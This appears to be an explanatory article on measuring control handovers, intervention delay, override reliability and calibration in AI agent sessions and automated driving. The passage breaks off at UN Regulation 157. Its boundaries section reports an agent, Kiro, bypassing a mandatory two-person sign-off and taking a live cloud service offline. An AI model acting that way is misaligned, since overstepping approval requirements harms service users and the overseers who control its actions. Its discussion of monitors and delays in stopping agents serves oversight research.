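# How to measure control handovers and human intervention in a single AI-assisted session

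## What has to be measured in a single session

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches the system at work and can change what it does. The system may be a car that steers itself or an AI agent, which is a language model that runs commands, edits files or buys things to reach a goal someone has given it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as two processes, monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This measure suits a hospital or a fleet of cars over a year, but it is less useful for a single drive or coding task, where usually no serious harm occurs whatever the person does.

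A session is one continuous stretch of work by a system and the people overseeing it. An assessor needs the session's log to judge it. The log is the time-stamped record of actions, requests, approvals, interventions and changes of control. Public accounts of failures are a poor substitute. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents involving deployed agents and found that the reports rarely describe details such as approval requirements consistently enough to classify.

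The assessor has four questions to ask of a session:

- Did control pass correctly between the system and the person?
- Did the system stay within its operational boundaries, the limits that its design, its permissions or its instructions place on where, when and how it may act?
- How fast did the person intervene, that is, act to change what the system was doing or was about to do?
- When the person overrode the system, putting their own decision in place of the system's, was the override right and did it take effect?

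A good result on one of these measures implies little about the others. For example, a user can stop an agent within a second but be wrong to do so, and an agent can break a rule in a session where control never changes hands.

### A correct handover

A session's control state is who is in charge at a given moment: the system, the person, or both, sharing the task in a defined way, as when a car holds its speed while the driver steers. A handover is a change of control state in either direction, and a takeover is a handover from the system to a person. A handover is correct if it was needed, it came in time, the receiver knew about it and had the context to act, and at every moment either one party was in charge or the two shared the task in a defined way.

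The condition about who was in charge is the easiest to check. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies, builds a transfer of control out of two events: one controller releases the switches, functions or signals through which it directs the system, and another takes them over. With a timestamp for each event, the assessor can compute a gap,

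$$g = t_{\text{taken over}} - t_{\text{released}}.$$

If $g$ is positive, nobody was in charge for that long. If it is negative, two parties were.

Both faults occur in aviation. *You have the flight controls*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives an eyewitness account of a small plane that touched down, swung round and scraped a wing on the grass. Two flight instructors climbed out, and each had thought the other was landing. *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), an advisory from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns of the opposite fault, in which an anxious student holds on to the controls and the instructor has to fight for them. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* sets out a handover procedure with three spoken steps. One pilot tells the other that they have the controls, the other says "I have the flight controls", and the first confirms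 this aloud after looking to check. A student handing back control stays on the controls until the instructor has claimed them. The procedure allows this brief overlap so that the controls are never left unattended, so a small negative gap with a clear confirmation is not a fault.

It is harder to tell whether the handover was needed. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), drivers of partly automated cars described unintended changes of control. One said that most of his were accidental, because he would tap the brake by reflex as he headed into a corner and the system would shut off. In a log, such an event can look exactly like a deliberate takeover. A handover that should have happened but did not is a bigger problem for the assessor, because it leaves no log entry.

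When the system gives warning, a person takes over "in time" if they are in control before the time budget runs out. The time budget is the interval between the takeover request, which is the system's signal asking a person to take control, and the moment the system can no longer cope. The person also has to know what they are taking over. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a review of robot safety, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say a handover should communicate the current state, the hazard, the active task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining. When there is more time, the person taking over can find out some of this themselves. *Passing the Baton* (2026), on shift changes in cybersecurity teams, lists strategies such as having the incoming person assess the current status and the outgoing person watch the newcomer's work for a while afterwards.

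A log can show that a screen displayed this information, but not that anyone took it in. The closest practical substitute is the record that Yang and colleagues ask for, which includes what information supported the transfer and whether the recipient actually took control.

### Staying inside the boundaries

Checking boundaries means comparing each logged action with the limits in force at that moment. This works only if the limits are written down precisely enough to show whether an action broke them. Yang and colleagues reject labels such as "indoor operation" because they leave out the tools, the load and the distance to people, all of which affect the risk. The limits can also change during a session, so a check at start-up is not enough. For example, a robot that may move at full speed in an empty workspace may have to slow down when a person walks in.

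Limits from different sources can conflict. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. Its access rights allowed the change, but company procedure forbade it, so an assessor who checked the agent's actions only against its access rights would find no breach.

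An unauthorised action is a breach even if the result is good. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that an agent can make exactly the tool call that a reference solution contains without anyone having authorised it. Task success and respect for boundaries therefore need separate scores. It also helps to count attempts that a safeguard blocked separately from breaches that went through, because blocked attempts are evidence about the agent, while completed breaches are also evidence about the safeguards.

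### Where the time goes

Intervention delay runs from the moment an intervention becomes necessary to the moment it takes effect. Six points mark it out. Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong folder at ten o'clock exactly:

| Point | Time in the example | Does the log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Onset: the need arises | 10:00:00 | Only in retrospect, once someone has judged which action was wrong |
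| Cue: the first sign the person could perceive | 10:00:04 | Yes, if the log records what appeared on the screen |
| Detection: the person notices | 10:00:15 | No; a click or eye-tracking gives an estimate |
| Decision: the person resolves to stop the agent | 10:00:19 | No |
| Action: the person presses stop | 10:00:21 | Yes |
| Effect: the deletion ceases | 10:00:24 | Yes, if the log records the end of the process as well as receipt of the command |

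The log divides the 24-second delay into 4 seconds before the cue, 17 seconds of human response and 3 seconds of stopping. It does not show how much of the 17 seconds was spent noticing and how much deciding. That split would help determine whether to improve the alert, which would address slow noticing, or the information, which would address slow deciding.

Published delays often cover only part of this span. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (2006), Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues define "intervention response time" as starting either when the operator recognises the problem or when the robot asks for help. They divide it into delivering the request, noticing it, understanding and planning, and execution. The person in the example took 6 seconds from recognising the problem to pressing the button. Had the agent asked for help at 10:00:04, the delay counted from the request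 would be 17 seconds. Driving research also usually counts takeover time from the request. Neither figure includes the 4 seconds when the agent was already deleting files and nobody could have known. Comparing delays from two studies without checking when each count starts can give a meaningless result.

The longest part of the delay can be the wait for human review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) considers AI monitors that correctly flag an agent's misconduct and then wait for staff to read the flags. If one incident produces 5,000 flags and staff can review about 50 a week, the queue takes 100 weeks to clear, and the agents may keep acting in the meantime. When software does the checking, that part of the delay can be measured directly. *AIR* (2026), a system that automatically handles incidents in agents, logs the time from when a rule is triggered to the finding that an incident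 has occurred, and then the time that containment and recovery take.

The last few seconds of the delay depend on the system. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that a stop command may arrive while an action is in progress, and the agent might abort the action at once or finish it first. A log that records only "stop received" leaves out the time this takes and so understates the delay.

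An average delay can mislead because it leaves out interventions that never happened. A person who reacts instantly to one problem and misses four others has an excellent average. Reports should therefore include the number of missed interventions and the time available to intervene alongside the delay. A delay of 24 seconds is quick for correcting a badly worded draft but too long to stop a folder deletion that takes ten seconds.

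### Hits, misses and false alarms

Now take a longer session. An agent performs 200 actions, of which 5 need intervention. The person intervenes 8 times, 3 of them rightly.

| | Intervention needed | No intervention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Person intervened | 3 hits | 5 false alarms |
| Person did not intervene | 2 misses | 190 correct passes |

The hit rate is the share of real needs for intervention that the person caught (3 out of 5, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the person interrupted (5 out of 195, or 2.6%). Precision is the share of interventions that were needed (3 out of 8, or 37.5%). The same five false alarms produce a low false-alarm rate and low precision because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones, so a person can leave 97% of harmless actions alone and still intervene unnecessarily most of the time they intervene.

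Accuracy alone is misleading here. The person judged 193 of the 200 actions correctly, or 96.5%, but someone who never intervened would have scored 97.5%. Counting only the problems caught is also misleading, because a person who interrupted all 200 actions would catch every problem. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing how well people work with AI assistants, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) therefore insist on measuring both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone. Studies of clinicians who accept or override computer advice measure correct reliance in the same two ways.

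Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate skill from caution. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In the model, the person forms an impression of how wrong each action looks and intervenes when that impression passes a threshold. Harmful actions look worse on average, but the impressions from harmful and harmless actions form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the basic version of the model, in which both curves have the same width.

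With hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $FA$, Peh and colleagues give the formulas

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve and $c$ is the response threshold. In the example $\Phi^{-1}(0.60)$ is 0.25 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.026)$ is −1.95, so d′ is about 2.2. A d′ of zero would mean that the person could not tell harmful actions from harmless ones at all. The threshold $c$ comes to 0.85, and a positive value means reluctance to intervene.

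The person can change their threshold at will, but mostly not their sensitivity. If they change the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful actions while d′ stays at 2.2, the false-alarm rate rises to about 18%, which means 35 needless interruptions in the session instead of 5. Catching more harmful actions with fewer needless interruptions requires a larger d′, which can come from training, better information or a display that makes harmful actions stand out.

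Where the threshold ought to lie depends on how common real needs are and on the cost of each mistake. The theory can also express it as a likelihood ratio β, the number of times likelier an impression must be for a harmful action than for a harmless one before the person acts. The best value is

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

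In this session the first fraction is 195/5, or 39. The person's β, which equals $e^{d'c}$, was about 6.5. That threshold would be right if a miss were six times as bad as a needless interruption. The person interrupts too readily if a miss means a slightly worse paragraph, and waits far too long if it means a lost database.

Short sessions often produce a hit rate of exactly 0 or 1, for which $\Phi^{-1}$ is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues adopt, adds one half to each count and one to each total. In the example, this lowers d′ from 2.20 to 2.12.

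These measures all assess the person's judgement. Override reliability, meaning how often overrides are correct and how often they take effect as intended, also depends on the system. If one of the three rightful stop commands arrived after the agent had finished the action, the person recognised 60% of the harmful actions but prevented 40%. In the extreme case, which ISO/IEC calls the "out of control state", a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. A person may also be right to step in but then do the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues separated incidents without timely intervention from incidents in which the intervention or handoff itself failed, because the people involved could have done different things about each kind. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control; the evidence has to come from what happened when someone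 pressed it.

### How much one session can prove

The 60% describes this session exactly, but it is a very weak estimate of how reliable the person is. The 95% confidence interval for catching 3 of 5 harmful actions runs from about 23% to 88%, using the Wilson method that Peh and colleagues suggest for reporting. The interval for the false-alarm rate is much narrower, roughly 1% to 6%, because it is based on 195 actions. Sensitivity (d′) depends on the hit rate as well, so it could lie anywhere between about 1.2 and 3.1 even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly.

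Even if the person had caught all five needs, the data would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. Showing with 95% confidence that someone misses fewer than one need in ten requires 29 needs in a row without a miss, or six flawless sessions at five needs per session.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the five needs are independent. A single misunderstanding at the start of a session may cause all five, and a person who grasps it once will catch the rest. Test designers have the same problem with several questions about one text, and Peh and colleagues follow the standard advice of treating such a group as a single item. Counted that way, the session might contain only one test of the person. The person also changes from one session to the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a system wears down the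 capacities that oversight requires. If so, last month's hit rate may overstate how well the same person oversees the system this month.

One good log can establish the facts of a session without any statistics, such as whether a handover left nobody in charge for four seconds, whether the agent wrote to a forbidden folder, and whether the stop command arrived before the deletion finished. One session can also prove that something is possible. A single miss under ordinary conditions disproves the claim that the arrangement catches everything, but it doesn't show how often such misses happen.

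### Calibration

Oversight is calibrated when the person's confidence and scrutiny match the actual chance that the system is wrong. Checking this requires the person to state their confidence or reveal it through behavior, such as how long they look before approving.

Suppose a reviewer approves 30 actions. For 20 of them, the reviewer is 90% sure that the action is fine, and 14 (70%) turn out to be fine. For the other 10, the reviewer is 60% sure, and 6 turn out to be fine. The reviewer is therefore overconfident at the 90% level but well calibrated at the 60% level. A common summary, the "reliability" component of the Brier score, squares the gap between stated confidence and the actual rate in each group, then averages over all the judgements: $(20 \times 0.2^2 + 10 \times 0^2)/30$, or about 0.027, where zero is perfect. For comparison, participants in *Miscalibrated AI improves human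 calibration* (2026) averaged between 0.06 and 0.07 at the start, and one of the three groups improved to 0.041. Twenty judgements are enough to give evidence of overconfidence here, since the 95% interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 48% to 85% and excludes the 90% that the reviewer claimed.

Scrutiny can go wrong in the same way. If this reviewer spent five seconds on each action they felt sure about and a minute on each one they doubted, they divided their time sensibly given what they believed, but six of the ten bad actions got only five seconds each.

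Detection has to be measured as well as calibration. In the 200-action session, 195 actions were fine, so someone who said they were 97.5% sure of every action would be perfectly calibrated without knowing which five to stop.

### Ground truth

To calculate any of these figures, someone has to know which five actions needed intervention. That knowledge is the ground truth, the standard against which an assessor judges an intervention or its absence, and it has to be independent of the interventions themselves. If the assessor assumes that the person stepped in only with good reason, and so infers the needs from the interventions, the hit rate and the precision are both 100% by construction.

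Outcomes are an unreliable standard for judging whether an intervention was needed. A successful intervention prevents the harm that would have shown it to be necessary, so it can look like a false alarm. An action that should have been stopped may also do no damage, by luck. Yang and colleagues want operators to record such "unsafe successes" and near misses, and caution that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, careful operators, incomplete reporting or chance. A written rule, such as one forbidding access to a folder, is a firmer standard where one exists. Many other cases require expert judgement, and experts disagree about when an agent needs interrupting. For some goals, there may be no single correct answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give the example of fairness, which has several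 definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

The choice changes the rates considerably. If a second assessor decides that two of the five false alarms were justified, the session has seven needs and five hits. The hit rate rises from 60% to 71% and the precision from 37.5% to 62.5%, although nothing in the session changed. An assessor can guard against wishful scoring by writing down the standard in advance and classifying the 200 actions with the interventions hidden. The assessor can put actions that the standard does not settle in a separate category and calculate the rates twice, once counting them as needs and once not.

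## Drivers taking back control from an automated car

Cars that steer and control their own speed still return control to a person in situations they cannot manage. How this happens depends on the level of automation, which researchers commonly describe using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. A Level 3 takeover therefore usually begins with this signal, and timing starts from there, while Level 2 drivers often step in without one.

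### From system limit to steady driving

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, put 57 drivers through nine takeovers each in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway with a 100 km/h limit while the driver did a memory task. Each takeover then went through five stages:

1. The car reached a system limit, in this case a crash blocking the lane ahead.
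2. It issued a takeover request, with three beeps and a text alert on the windscreen.
3. The time budget began to run. The request came seven seconds before the car would have hit the obstruction, which at 100 km/h is about 194 metres away.
4. The driver made a first conscious input by steering or braking.
5. The driver changed lanes, passed the crash and settled into stable driving.

A takeover continues after the driver's first input. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the driver still has to resolve the situation that prompted the request and go on driving by hand. In one study it cites, some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to prevent a collision.

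Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, model the recovery with a simple formula. If a driver takes over with performance $A_0$, where 1 is normal, and recovers at a fixed rate $r$, then performance $t$ seconds later is

$$A(t) = \min(1,\; A_0 + rt).$$

A driver who starts at 0.6 and regains 0.05 per second is back to normal after 8 seconds. This steady recovery is an assumption for simulating traffic, and real drivers may recover less evenly.

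If the driver does not respond, a Level 3 car can perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", typically a gradual stop. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), drivers waking from sleep had 30 seconds to take over. A voice asked them to do so, and a tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. If they had not taken over by then, the car came to a standstill.

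Xu and colleagues give 3 m/s² as an example of the braking involved in such a stop, and at that rate a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 129 metres. If the obstruction is 194 metres away, the car would reach it in seven seconds without braking, but it can wait only 2.4 seconds for the driver before it has to start braking. It can wait longer if it can brake harder.

### When the clock stops

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some end the interval when the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or a finger on the button that ends automation. Others end it at the driver's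 first meaningful input to the car's direction or speed, usually defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down.

If a driver grips the wheel after 1.6 seconds and turns it after 2.9, either figure could count as the takeover time. The review uses the time of the meaningful input, which here is the turn at 2.9 seconds. Getting hands and feet into position is closer to a reflex, and the time it takes does not change significantly between scenarios, so it is not very useful for judging how hard a takeover was.

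The thresholds measure conscious control only indirectly. A startled driver who jerks the wheel passes the 2-degree test, while a driver who calmly takes over on a straight road may not need to steer or brake enough to meet a threshold for some time. Some researchers instead use a steering acceleration above 5 degrees per second squared, which can give a different time for the same takeover.

It can also be unclear when to start timing. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) excluded experiments that presented a hazard and a takeover request at different moments, because it was unclear which one the driver had responded to. In one of these experiments, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request.

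### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from the 129 studies that met their criteria. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of the spread in takeover times comes from differences between the experimental tasks. Drivers who had to brake when they saw a red stop sign took an average of 0.87 seconds in one study, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds in another. A long time budget added an average of 1.35 seconds compared with a short one. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Age had no consistent effect.

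Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers took to resume control in non-urgent situations. Their 26 drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper until the system prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and reading made their times longer and more varied. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argues that designers should accommodate the full range of times rather than the mean or the median.

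The reason is that takeover times are skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take far longer, and these are the drivers a time budget has to protect. A worked example shows how badly the mean serves them. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, that puts the median at 2.42. If the times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, the same ratio also fixes the spread and the 95th percentile:

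$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln 1.123} \approx 0.48, \qquad T_{95} = 2.42 \times e^{1.645\,\sigma} \approx 5.3 \text{ seconds}.$$

One driver in twenty takes longer than that, about twice the mean. Drivers also need time to steer or brake once they are in control. Liang and colleagues' review describes an experiment that tested margins of three to six seconds between the takeover and the system limit. Four seconds was the shortest margin that met the experimenters' target for collisions. Applied to the example, this gives:

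| Fixed time budget | Drivers not yet in control when it ends | Drivers with less than 4 seconds left after taking over |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (the mean) | 40% | 100% |
| 5 s | 6.6% | 97% |
| 7 s | 1.4% | 33% |
| 10 s | 0.2% | 3% |

If the time budget for taking back control equals the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, two drivers in five will not take over in time. A budget of seven seconds, which is common in research, still leaves a third of drivers without the four-second margin.

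These percentages are probably optimistic. Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so the real benefit of a ten-second budget would be smaller than the table suggests. Study averages also exclude drivers who never respond. In relaxed conditions, the curve underestimates the chance of very slow takeovers. It gives a 25.7-second takeover a probability of one in two million, yet Eriksson and Stanton observed one in a study of only 26 drivers. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their data to set a safe time budget, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

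A budget can also be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Most recommended budgets are between 5 and 15 seconds, and the right one depends on speed. One study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive budget, which adds a buffer to the takeover time the car predicts for the particular driver and situation. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets exceeded the typical takeover time by 6.00 seconds on average.

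An assessor reviewing one drive can do the same subtraction with the actual figures. A driver who took back control 4 seconds into a 7-second time budget did so in time and had 3 seconds left to avoid the obstacle. The assessor can judge from what happened next whether those 3 seconds were enough.

### Judging how well the driver took over

Measures of takeover quality cover the driving that follows a request or a takeover. One of the main ones is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision, or TTC, is how long it would take to hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their present speeds:

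$$\text{TTC} = \frac{s}{c},$$

where $s$ is the gap and $c$ is the closing speed, the amount by which the car behind is faster. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the TTC is 3 seconds. The minimum is the lowest value reached during the takeover, and a low one means a close call.

Other measures look at how violently the driver braked or steered and how well the car kept to its lane. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, used thresholds including these to pick out takeovers for a closer safety review:

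| Measure | Threshold for review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | Below 2 s in the 5 s after takeover | A car following dangerously close at the same speed has no TTC, because it is not closing |
| Strongest braking | Above 5 m/s² in the first 3 s | Hard braking may be the right response |
| Fastest steering movement | Above about 81° per second in the first 3 s | A swerve may prevent a crash |
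| Lane deviation (distance from the lane's centre) | Above 0.85 m within 3 s before or after | The driver may have moved over on purpose |
| Minimum time to line crossing | Below 1 s in the 5 s after takeover | It depends on the car detecting the lane lines correctly |

Time to line crossing works like TTC but sideways. For a car drifting outwards, it is

$$\text{TLC} = \frac{w/2 - |d|}{|\dot d|},$$

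where $w$ is the lane width, $d$ the distance from the centre and $\dot d$ the speed of the drift. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 0.75 metres off centre and drifting at 0.5 m/s has 2 seconds before it crosses the line.

The measures can conflict. A driver who brakes very hard may achieve a long minimum TTC but jolt the passengers and give the car behind less time to react. Composite ratings are meant to resolve such conflicts by combining several measures into one result. Xu and colleagues list the Takeover Controllability Rating, the Takeover Performance Score and the Takeover Performance Index. How a composite ranks two drivers can depend on how much weight it gives to safety and how much to comfort, and researchers have not agreed on a standard weighting. Reporting the separate measures next to the composite lets readers see which one most affected the result.

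### Awareness, and why fast can be bad

Situation awareness is how well a driver perceives what is around the car, understands it and anticipates what will happen next. A car's log does not record it, so researchers have to measure it another way. In their simulator experiment, Liang and colleagues asked drivers after each takeover to rate how alert they had been before the request, how well they understood the situation, how much attention they had to spare and how well they could anticipate the steps needed to regain control. These ratings depend on memory, and a driver who has just avoided a crash may overrate how much they understood beforehand.

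Du, Yang and Zhou (2020) point out in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* that questioning drivers during a takeover would interfere with it. They instead used sensors to track the gaze, pulse and skin conductance of 102 drivers. Before the request, drivers with a harder memory task scanned a narrower area and spent less time looking at the road, which suggests lower awareness. Drivers given four seconds' warning blinked less and had a stronger skin response than those given seven, both signs of greater strain. Sensors can record continuously without interrupting the driver, but they measure only where the eyes pointed and how the body reacted, so they can miss when a driver looks straight at a lorry but misjudges its speed.

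Liang and colleagues used questionnaires and eye tracking to test how well drivers' awareness predicted their responses in 466 takeovers. Adding awareness to a model based on drivers' characteristics cut its prediction error by 9% for the time to press the manual-mode button, 10% for the time to look at the road, and 6% for takeover time. A measure of spare capacity (the driver's ability minus the demands of the task) cut the error for takeover time by 12%. Awareness seems to matter most for the initial, reflexive reactions. However, the drivers rated themselves after the takeover, so their ratings may partly reflect how it went.

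A fast takeover may be just a reflex. The driver in the previous section who accidentally tapped the brake as he headed into a corner would have had a very short takeover time. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with short time budgets or high mental workload responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

A fast takeover can also be a sign of danger, because drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent. In Zhang and colleagues' data, takeover times averaged 3.95 seconds in low-urgency situations and 2.25 seconds in high-urgency ones. An assessor who ranked drives only by how quickly the driver took over would tend to rate the most dangerous drives as the best.

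### Takeovers without a request

Only 34 of Zhang and colleagues' 520 averages come from conditions without a takeover request, but at Level 2, drivers often take over simply because they do not like what the car is doing. Wang and Zhou studied such takeovers on real roads, in cars with advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). Their dataset, ADAS-TO, has 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the assistance switched off to ten seconds after, with synchronised data on the car's motion and the driver's use of the controls. The recordings came from openpilot, open-source software that either drove the car itself or logged what the manufacturer's system did.

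Drivers made many of these takeovers because they wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Reviewers watched the clips to exclude such cases and kept 6,206 takeovers that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. The sorting was imperfect, and in a blind check of 325 clips, the labels agreed 79.4% of the time.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the assistance switched off. The median lead was 0.08 seconds. If the first input counts as taking over, the typical gap between release and takeover was slightly negative, meaning that the driver's control and the assistance briefly overlapped. Drivers acted first partly because pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off. Wang and Zhou caution that differences this small depend on how each car times its signals. The order could still matter in a legal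 dispute over who was driving.

In 2,031 of the events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. The study's other main finding is that in 78.5% of these events, the minimum time to collision (TTC) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average TTC reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

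It would be wrong to conclude that the drivers made things worse. Braking takes time to change the cars' relative speed, and meanwhile the gap keeps shrinking. Wang and Zhou give the rate at which TTC changes as

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2},$$

where $b$ is how quickly the closing speed falls. TTC starts to rise only when $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$. For the car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, that is 3.3 m/s². Suppose the driver brakes so that the closing speed falls by a steady 2 m/s². The car stops closing with 5 metres to spare, so the braking was sufficient. Yet TTC goes on falling for 2.8 seconds, from 3 seconds to 2.2. A successful takeover can therefore count towards the 78.5%.

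The recordings also cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. But they do show that an assessor who stops measuring when the driver takes over will often miss the most dangerous moment. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the closing conflicts were resolved within five seconds, meaning TTC had returned to its earlier level or the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead. That estimate is less certain than the 78.5%, because tracking of that vehicle failed in 772 of the 2,031 events.

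Logged data about the vehicle ahead can also be wrong. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the log, appeared in it late or did not match the logged data. A time to collision (TTC) calculated from such a log may be badly wrong, so the assessor also needs the video.

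Without a takeover request, an assessor also has no obvious moment to start timing from. The switch-off is easy to find in a log, but the driver has usually begun to act by then, so a takeover time measured from the switch-off would be negative. The driver's first input is also too late to use as the starting point, so someone has to judge afterwards when the need to take over arose.

Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how people normally brake to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over. They then applied it to the period before takeovers to estimate, at each moment, how a typical driver would have responded over the previous second. They measured "looming", the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of time to collision (TTC). Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car produced more looming than the model predicted. Each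 extra 0.01 per second of looming raised the odds of a switch-off in the next quarter-second by about 20%. At a TTC of 3 seconds, an increase of that size shortens the TTC to about 2.9 seconds.

This is far from a reliable starting point for the clock. When Wang and Zhou used their full statistical model as an alarm, it detected 48% of the takeovers at a setting that also raised false alarms in 5.3% of the comparison episodes, in which the assistance stayed on. More fundamentally, the model predicts when drivers do take over, which is not always when they should, so using it as the ground truth would mean judging drivers by what other drivers usually do.

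The dataset cannot be used to calculate a miss rate either. All 16,446 clips come from cases where the assistance switched off, so they exclude drivers who should have stepped in but did not.

### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all the experiments behind the published takeover times took place in simulators. Of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, only five used a real car. Times on the road may be quite different. Liang and colleagues' review cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' data. The two figures are hard to compare directly, however, because manufacturers' test cars normally carry alert, trained safety drivers, while volunteers in a simulator are often busy with a task the experimenters have given them.

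Simulators could bias the results in either direction. People may react more slowly in one because nobody can get hurt. But participants also know that a request to take over is coming, and they get to practise. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the request came within a minute of the start of each of nine sessions. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster, on top of the one-second gain from having done it before. A commuter whose car has not issued a request in months has neither advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulator results may still get the direction of an effect right, for example that holding a phone slows people down, even where the number of seconds is wrong.

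ADAS-TO avoids these problems because it records driving in real traffic. However, much of the data comes from volunteers, some of whom shared far more drives than others. It also covers Level 2 driving, in which the driver is supposed to watch the road, so it cannot show how someone absorbed in a film would take back control.

Real cars may also give drivers less warning than researchers study. Takeover requests in research typically come 3 to 7 seconds before a collision. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests in which two cars reached the limits of their steering assistance and left their lane. One car gave an average of 0.56 seconds' warning before it crossed the line, and the other gave 0.47. Both are shorter than 0.69 seconds, the fastest average takeover time in any of the 129 studies.

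## Official records of who was driving

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the driver or the car was in control. Regulators have tried two ways of recording this. United Nations rules require the car to store a time-stamped entry when control changes or certain other events occur. Until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often the automation was switched off.

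### How a car asks for a takeover under UN rules

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 technology that drives the car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

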